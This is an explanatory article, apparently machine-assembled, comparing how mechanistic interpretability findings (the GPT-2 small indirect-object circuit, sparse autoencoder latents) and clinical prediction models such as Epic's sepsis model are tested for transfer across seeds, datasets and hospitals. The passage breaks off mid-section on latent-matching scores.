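# Do mechanistic interpretability findings transfer across datasets, seeds and sites?

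## What would it mean for an interpretability finding to transfer?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. A typical finding is that a particular unit responds to legal citations, or that certain components copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Such findings usually come from studying one network on one set of inputs, with one run of an analysis tool. A finding transfers if it reappears when some of those things change. Medicine routinely addresses a similar problem through external validation, in which a model built to predict which patients will fall ill is tested, unchanged, by other teams on patients from another place or time. Interpretability has no settled equivalent, partly because "the same finding" can mean several things.

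### Inside a language model

Interpretability researchers often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards (124 million parameters). Like other language models, it reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits have higher probabilities.

At each token position, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Twelve layers then read the list in turn, and each adds something to it. The numbers the model computes are its activations. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and brings over a transformed version of the information there. Each layer also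 has an MLP, a block that works on one position at a time. If x is the stream entering a layer and hⱼ(x) is the output of head j, the attention step replaces x with x + Σⱼ hⱼ(x). Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can study each head's contribution separately. Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

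In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this machinery handles one small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bag to", the natural next word is "Mary". Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task. The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

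### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single numbers in the stream rarely have a clear meaning. Many researchers assume instead that concepts correspond to directions, which are patterns across all 768 numbers, and that a model uses more of these directions than the stream has numbers. A feature is a direction that stands for one concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that looks for features. It takes an activation vector x and tries to rebuild it from a few ingredients. In the version that Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, study, the rebuilt vector is

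x̂ = D · TopK(Ex + e) + d

The SAE's units are called latents. The encoder E has one row for each latent, and Ex + e gives each latent a value. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D holds one direction per latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions plus the offset d. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over a very large number of activations. The decoder's directions after training are called the dictionary. A widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 latents, 32 for each number in the stream.

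An older design limits the number of active latents with a penalty instead of a hard cap. It computes z = ReLU(Ex + e), which turns negative values into zeros, and trains on ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The last term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) prefer TopK, partly because the L1 penalty also shrinks latents that should be active.

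Neither loss includes a term for concepts. A person or another language model labels each latent afterwards by reading the passages on which it is active, so Paulo and Belrose use "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the concept it may represent. A latent may not represent the concept in its label. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran IOI sentences through the 24,576-latent SAE and found that latent 17,491, whose published label concerns cryptographic keys, was active when somebody in the sentence handed over "the keys" and almost inactive for the other seven objects. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a trained SAE supports the claim that its directions reconstruct the activations sparsely, but doesn't settle whether they are the only set of concepts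 that would.

### Finding a circuit by patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The usual way to look for one is activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of the model. For IOI it goes like this:

1. Run the model on a corrupted sentence, for instance with Alice, Bob and Charlie in place of Mary, John and John, and save every head's output.
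2. Run it on the original sentence, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved version.
3. Record how far the logit difference falls.
4. Repeat for each of the 144 heads.

A large fall means the model needed that head's information. The reverse experiment pastes a head's original activations into the corrupted run to test whether that head alone can restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two experiments can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. The choice of corrupted sentence also matters, because patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Both versions of the IOI sentence call for a person's name, so patching would miss a component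 that only signals that a name comes next.

Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, in which the pasted activation reaches only a chosen destination. When the destination was the final logits, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out. These heads, which the team called name mover heads, attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. When the team fed names through the heads' weights, the input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Working backwards, the team found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and further heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads.

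They then tested the circuit by knocking out every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the whole model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. Other checks gave the circuit less support. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A search for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model diverge found some that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the whole model's logit difference. "The IOI circuit" is therefore a set of heads that does well on particular tests, and other sets might do as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) says that recent work increasingly challenges the assumption that each task has one stable circuit.

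### What can change, and what stays fixed

| What changes | What stays fixed | With the IOI example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary seed | The model, the SAE's training text and its order, all settings | Train the same SAE again from new random weights |
| Model seed | Architecture, training text, training recipe | Train another GPT-2 small from scratch |
| Prompts, same source (resampling) | Model, dictionary, templates, settings | Draw new sentences from the 15 templates |
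| Prompts, new source | Model, dictionary, settings | Use other sentence forms, or sentences from novels |
| Dictionary's training data | Model, dictionary seed, settings | Train the SAE on news instead of general web text |
| Analyst's settings | Model, prompts | Choose another corruption, cut-off or score |
| Site | The model and the finished finding | None: the sentences come from a generator |

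The word "seed" is ambiguous because every random process has one. Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights of the SAE. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also report a check over five seeds, but they seeded the sentence generator, so the prompts changed while the model and the SAE stayed the same. GPT-2 small failed on 75.0 to 93.3% of the "keys" sentences in all five runs, but latent 17,491, the proposed explanation, was the strongest marker of failure in only one. The latent was already a poor candidate for a cause, because deleting its contribution did not improve accuracy on those sentences (6.7% before, 4.4% after).

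Comparisons often change two things at once. An SAE is trained on one network's activations, so comparing features across model seeds normally changes the dictionary too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate on IOI, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model to output the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues only required it to rank that name above the other one. The two teams also used different sentences, so the gap can't be attributed to scoring alone.

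*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the analyst's settings decide whether a finding transfers. The study used five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained with the same recipe and differing only in seed. It looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, meaning that pasting in those heads' outputs from another sentence made the model prefer that sentence's answer. When the required success rate was 90%, all five models needed two heads. At 95%, some needed two and others three. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three even at 90%, but its training recipe was also different, so this is weak evidence about the effect of seed.

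Site matters for networks that read data collected at a particular place, such as scans or clinical notes. Moving to another hospital changes the patients, the equipment and the recording habits together, so if a finding fails to transfer, we can't tell from that alone which change was responsible.

### One model or models in general

How much of the table a researcher has to work through depends on whether the finding is about one model or a population of models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows two terms from psychology for these kinds of claim. An idiographic claim describes one individual, here a model instance with its own architecture, parameters and training data. A nomothetic claim describes a population of models, and each model the researcher examines is a sample from it.

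A claim about one model, such as GPT-2 small, doesn't have to hold for the same architecture trained from another seed, which may use different attention heads. It does have to hold when the data are resampled and when the analyst's settings are changed within reason. If it concerns an SAE feature, it also has to hold when the dictionary is trained from a new seed and on new data. A claim that fails these tests describes the tool more than the model. It has to hold on new kinds of prompt only if its wording covers them. A claim that meets these requirements may be all that an auditor of one deployed system wants.

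A claim about models in general needs all of that plus new model seeds, and then new sizes, architectures and training sets, up to the edge of whatever population the researcher names. Trott argues that the field does aim at such claims but has no clear principles for saying which models form a representative sample. The claim also needs different wording. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "head 9.9" has no counterpart in another model. What might carry over is a head's function, its rough depth, the point in training at which it appears, its relations to other heads, or its place in the space of weights. These need not travel together. Trott followed heads that attend to the immediately preceding token through several seeds of Pythia, a family of open models, and found that they appeared at about the same time in training but in varying layers. (How to decide that two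 parts match is a technical problem of its own.)

Whether a finding transfers can depend on the level of description, even within one model. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traced SAE features through GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence, then swapped the first two names. The same heads were involved both times, but the features passing through them were completely different. In one order the features marked "Mary" as the name after "and"; in the other, they marked it as a likely main topic. This is a single pair of sentences, so it shows only that the heads can stay the same while the features change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a method, in which researchers vary the conditions, check which description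 remains stable, and are prepared to abandon the level of description they started with.

### One claim at four widths

"Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small moves the name" could mean any of the following.

1. **On sentences from the 15 templates, head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the indirect object into the prediction.** This needs resampling and a change of analyst's settings. Patching results cover only the kind of prompt behind them, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, and this wording stays inside that limit. It also has support from a different method: *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies all three name movers as name-copying heads. The same analysis finds that they implement many other relations, so "moves the name" is the head's job on this task and not a full description of it.

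2. **GPT-2 small relies on head 9.9 whenever a sentence calls for an indirect object.** Now the prompts must come from new sources. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. The heads that normally suppress John then attended to the second Mary as well, which their account of the circuit does not cover. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the circuit on variants of this sort.

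3. **Every model from GPT-2 small's training recipe contains a head that does what 9.9 does.** The head's number drops out and new model seeds come in. In each of the five models that He and colleagues compared, exactly one pair of heads carried the answer at the 90% level. That fits the claim without establishing it, because heads can carry the answer without copying a name in the way 9.9 does.

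4. **Transformer language models finish such sentences with heads that copy whichever name other heads have not suppressed.** This needs other sizes, architectures and training data. A first look by Wang and colleagues at the larger GPT-2 medium found that some of the heads driving its answer did not attend to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the circuit in that model with minor differences. Two models from one family are a very small sample of the population in the claim.

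## How does clinical research test whether a prediction model transfers?

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or a chest X-ray, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Some of these models are short regression equations, and others are neural networks with millions of parameters. Like a claim about attention heads, a claim about such a model's accuracy holds for some population, and researchers have to find out which one but often don't. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 600 models for the prognosis of covid-19 alone. They write that very few prediction models reach routine use, partly because researchers test them poorly, or not at all, on the patients doctors would use them for.

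### Testing on old patients and new ones

The easiest test scores a model on the same patients researchers used to build it. This overstates the model's performance, because a model fits accidents of its own data as well as real patterns. Collins and colleagues measured the effect with records of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models of 28-day mortality from four real predictors and ten unrelated to the outcome, then scored them on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating patients who died from those who survived. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815, while models built on small subsets scored anywhere from 0.7 to almost 1 on their own data.

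Internal validation corrects for this optimism without collecting new data. It estimates how the model would do on other patients from the same population. Many researchers split their patients at random into a building set and a test set, but this wastes data, and a researcher who dislikes the result can split again. Collins and colleagues prefer bootstrapping:

1. Build the model on all n patients and measure its performance on them.
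2. Draw n patients at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Repeat every step of model building on this sample, including the choice of predictors.
4. Measure how much better the new model does on its own sample than on the original patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times and subtract the average gap from the performance in step 1.

Because step 3 repeats the whole analysis, the bootstrap tests the procedure that produced the model and not just one equation.

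External validation tests a prediction model on patients from outside its development data. Temporal validation uses patients from the same place at a different time, usually later, and geographic validation uses patients from somewhere else. The model must stay unchanged in both cases, and Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, explicitly exclude refitting from the definition of external validation. Holding back the last two years of the development data is a weaker test, which Collins and colleagues class as internal validation.

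Internal-external cross-validation tests a model on data that come in clusters, such as hospitals or regions. Researchers leave out one cluster, build the model on the rest, test it on the cluster they left out, and repeat this for each cluster. They then build the final model on all the data. Researchers used this method to develop and test ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, with data from 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. The model's score in the held-out regions stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

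*Assessing the Generalizability of Prognostic Information* (Justice, Covinsky and Berlin, 1999) divided generalisability into reproducibility (the model holds up on new samples from the same population) and transportability (it holds up in a different population). Debray and colleagues added in 2015 that an "external" study can test either one. A study at a second hospital with nearly identical patients mostly tests reproducibility. They advised researchers to measure how similar the original and new patients are, for example by fitting a second model to predict which group a patient came from. If that model barely beats chance, the study tests reproducibility. For the IOI circuit, new sentences from the 15 templates would test reproducibility, and sentences from novels would test transportability.

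Debray and colleagues focused on case mix, the distribution of patient characteristics in a sample. Case mix can change a model's score even if every relationship in the model still holds, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median score fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised it to 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the external patients being more alike, which is plausible because they were in clinical trials with strict entry rules.

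### Discrimination and calibration

The scores so far measure discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also called AUROC or the c statistic). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half.

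Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio,

O/E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise. A ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average. A second measure, the calibration slope, is the number b that comes from fitting

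ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p))

to the new patients, where p is the predicted risk and P the actual one. The ideal slope is 1. A smaller slope means that the predictions are too extreme: too high for patients at high risk, too low for those at low risk.

A model can keep its discrimination at a new hospital but lose its calibration. Suppose hospital A builds a model and hospital B tests it, each with 1,000 patients. At both hospitals, the model assigns a risk of 60% to 200 patients and 10% to the other 800, so the average predicted risk is 20%.

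| Group | Predicted risk | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients | 60% | 120 (60%) | 65 (32.5%) |
| 800 patients | 10% | 80 (10%) | 35 (4.4%) |
| All 1,000 | 20% | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |

At hospital A, 60% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones are in the high-risk group. If we pick one ill and one healthy patient, the model ranks them correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and ties them with probability 0.42, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. At hospital B the shares are 65% and 15%, and the same calculation gives 0.75. But O/E has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The calibration slope is 0.90, so nearly all of the error is a uniform overestimate. If hospital B orders a biopsy for anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%, it will order 1,000 biopsies, 800 of them for patients whose real risk is 4.4%. The AUC does not reflect this error because it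 depends only on the order of the predictions, which would stay the same if every predicted risk were halved.

Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while 2.8% died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

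O/E can also mislead if it is the only measure of calibration. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its O/E was almost perfect, at 1.01, but its slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated risks above about 20%. They still considered the model potentially useful, since doctors' decisions were more likely to depend on risks between 5% and 10%, where the predictions were accurate.

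### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic medical record software to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

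The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), used records from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and its AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom a warning would have mattered most.

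Some of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. One of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the author considered imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Case mix also mattered, as the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Other validations of the model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*), so neither Michigan's 0.63 nor Epic's figure is the model's general accuracy.

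University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss when researchers restricted it to data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model's predictors included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection, so the model was at least partly detecting the doctors' own suspicion. An AUC can't reveal this, because a signal that comes from doctors' decisions raises it just as much as one the model finds independently.

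### X-ray networks that could tell hospitals apart

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined a different kind of shortcut in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals, and took the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then measured each network's AUC on images not used in training.

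| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. In the pooled set, many of the pairs used to calculate the AUC combine a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, and a network can rank those correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the images and gave each patient their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861.

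The team then trained a separate network to identify the source of an image. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. This shows that the images contain information about their source, but not that pneumonia networks use it. To test whether they do, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

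That experiment is good evidence of a shortcut, because it changed only how the cases were divided. Whether the shortcut made the network worse in Indiana is less clear, because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The hospitals also labelled their images by different methods, which may explain some of the differences in the table. Still, the networks that relied most on which hospital an image came from would have scored best in the usual test on held-out images from the same source.

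### What researchers do after a failure

The simplest repair is recalibration. Researchers keep the model's weights and adjust the final risks, either by shifting all of them by a constant on the log-odds scale (the a in the equation above) or by correcting the slope too. In the two-hospital example, a shift alone turns the predictions of 60% and 10% into about 35% and 3.8%, close to the observed 32.5% and 4.4%. A variant for models that go out of date uses all years of data to estimate the effects of the predictors, and only the most recent years to estimate the baseline risk. Shifting the risks or correcting the slope doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. Recalibration could therefore have helped EuroSCORE, but it could not have improved a sepsis model's AUC of 0.63.

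If a model ranks patients poorly, researchers need to refit it by estimating the weights again on new data, or build a new model with different predictors. Either option takes more data and produces a model that nobody has validated, because the earlier tests were of the original model.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built with a different method (gradient-boosted trees), which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside the old version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered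 antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

The improvement is real, but all four systems had fine-tuned the model on local data before using it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new design. The figures also depend on the unit of scoring. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when each hospital encounter counted once and 0.72 when every prediction during the stay counted separately. The sites also still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected. Even at the locally correct thresholds, only 13 to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

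A third response is to narrow the model's intended population. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. This removes unreliable predictions, but it also excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, leaving some patients without a warning. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients have on arrival than those that begin in hospital, which might justify narrowing its use further. More than 100 organisations were still running the original version in August 2025, according to Epic.

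### Does validation ever end?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a single external validation doesn't show that a prediction model transfers, and that nobody should call a model "validated". Patients differ between places, even among hospitals of the same type in one country. Measurements differ too. A network that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78, which fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients matched on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner. Both patients and measurements also change over time, as with EuroSCORE, so a single external validation describes performance in only one place and period. Their best example is a model of covid-19 mortality that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the expected range in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to expected deaths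 (O/E), the range was 0.23 to 1.89, so a study of one cohort could have found that the model predicted far too many deaths or far too few.

No finite number of tests guarantees the next result, so no model can meet this standard, and "never validated" applies equally to a model that has worked in fifty hospitals and to one that has worked in two. Van Calster and colleagues agree that good, consistent results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, but insist that there would still be no guarantee. They recommend measuring how much performance varies instead of giving a verdict, which seems right whether or not one accepts that a model is never validated. Current practice is far from this. In intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that fewer than half of the studies of AI models for sepsis outcomes reported any external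 validation, and that many relied on the same few public databases.

In targeted validation, Riley and colleagues want the test data to represent the population and setting in which doctors will use the model, because results on a convenient dataset from elsewhere are weak evidence of how it will perform there. Validity then applies to a specific use, such as predicting outcomes for emergency patients at a given hospital. This approach can require more testing or less. Collins and colleagues think a careful internal validation may be enough at first if the development data are large and already represent the target, and they criticise journals that demand an external validation with every new model. Authors under that pressure may choose whatever dataset is at hand, or report only a favourable one.

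Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) object in *All models are local* that developers can't always identify the target population in advance, because companies sell the same model to hospitals on several continents. A developer could reply that each sale creates a new target and needs its own test, but Youssef and colleagues propose something close to that themselves. Timing is also a problem because the data always come from before deployment, while the model is used on patients who come after it.

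Their alternative is recurring local validation. Each hospital tests the model on its own records before using it, or runs it in "silent mode", where the software stores the predictions without showing them to doctors. The hospital then fine-tunes the model if necessary and repeats the checks for as long as the model is in use. They doubt that models which depend on how a hospital works should transfer at all. If a predictor of readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. Performance can differ even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a network for detecting covid-19 in X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution and an overlapping period.

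Youssef and colleagues consider one objection, that a hospital without data of its own could rely on results from a similar population. They answer that there is no validated measure of similarity, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. Other objections are harder to answer:

- A local test can reward a local shortcut. Within Mount Sinai alone, a network distinguished X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Zech and colleagues concluded that building and testing a model at one site doesn't remove the problem, and that data from a varied set of hospitals can expose it.
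- Small hospitals may not have enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, that means roughly 4,500 to 9,000 encounters. MetroHealth sees that many in a few weeks, but a small hospital might need a year or more, and would have to start again after each update.
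- One hospital's results don't explain themselves. Wong and colleagues could connect the weaker results to specialist referral centres only because they had four health systems to compare.
- Once a model is in use, it affects the data that will test it. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the outcome, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. The bias can also run the other way. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. But the hospitals already had alerts from the old version, so there was no recent period without alerts to compare with, and running both versions silently was not feasible because the hospitals relied on them for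 care.

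## How can we tell whether two features or two circuits are the same?

A hospital that tests another hospital's prediction model can match the model's weights to its own data by name, because the weight for age applies to age in both places. Latents only have numbers, and the numbering is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this by rearranging the rows of a trained SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way. Every latent keeps its direction and its values, and the rebuilt vector stays the same because the order of a sum doesn't matter. But the number 17,491 now refers to a different latent. An SAE with n latents has n! orderings, and training from a new seed could end in any of them. The order of attention heads within a layer is just as arbitrary. Any comparison between separately trained dictionaries or models therefore has to start by matching their parts.

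### Matching latents by direction

The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions a and b:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length, because doubling the length of a latent's direction and halving its values would leave its contribution unchanged. Both SAEs have to be trained on the same layer of the same model, since otherwise their directions belong to different spaces.

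Many researchers count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Paulo and Belrose used this cut-off after finding that the cosine similarities of matched latents fell into a high group and a low group. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use it too. The cut-off is a convention, and where the similarities don't fall into two clear groups, the share of latents counted as matched will depend heavily on it.

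There are two common ways to choose partners. Mean maximum cosine pairs each latent in dictionary A with its nearest neighbour in dictionary B and averages the results:

MMC(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

One-to-one matching uses each latent in B only once. It looks for the permutation π that makes Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i)) as large as possible, and the Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying all n! options. Suppose each dictionary has three latents, with these cosines:

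| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Using maximum cosine, A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B3. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so 3 of 3 latents in A have a match, with a mean cosine of 0.88. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 because this gives a higher total cosine, 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 2.15, than the 1.90 from pairing A2 with B1. A2 is then paired with B2 at a cosine of 0.30, so only 2 of 3 pairs pass, and the mean is 0.72. The maximum cosine result also depends on whether we start from A or B. The best cosines for B1, B2 and B3 are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, so only 2 of 3 latents in B have a match in A.

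Both counts can be informative. In what researchers call feature splitting, A1 and A2 may be two halves of a concept that B represents with one latent, as when one dictionary separates American from British legal citations. Everything in A then has a counterpart in B, but the two dictionaries divide the concept differently. The choice of count has made little difference on real SAEs so far. Paulo and Belrose found that it hardly changed the share of matched latents, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly identical sets of matched latents both ways.

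One-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, however poor the match, so a further condition is needed to decide which pairs count as the same feature. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared only if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions produce the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Agreement on the partner isn't enough because, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the two matchings can agree while the cosines stay moderate. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of latents that pass by maximum cosine and the share that pass a stricter test. A figure such as "70% of features matched" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

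### Scores for whole dictionaries and for single latents

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which averages the cosines after one-to-one matching:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

In the example above it is 0.72. The absolute value treats opposite directions as identical. This is questionable for SAEs, because a latent's value is normally zero or positive, so two latents with opposite directions have opposite effects on the activations. Because PW-MCC is an average, a value of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that four fifths of the pairs match perfectly and the rest are perpendicular.

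Two dictionaries could also agree with each other and both be wrong. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data they generated from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. During training, agreement between SAEs followed the same trend as agreement with the true directions, which reached about 0.97 for TopK SAEs. But these SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true directions, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

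PW-MCC compares two runs and gives one score for the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a score for each latent, so they trained many SAEs, took one as the anchor, and estimated the probability that latent i of the anchor reappears in another run:

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7]

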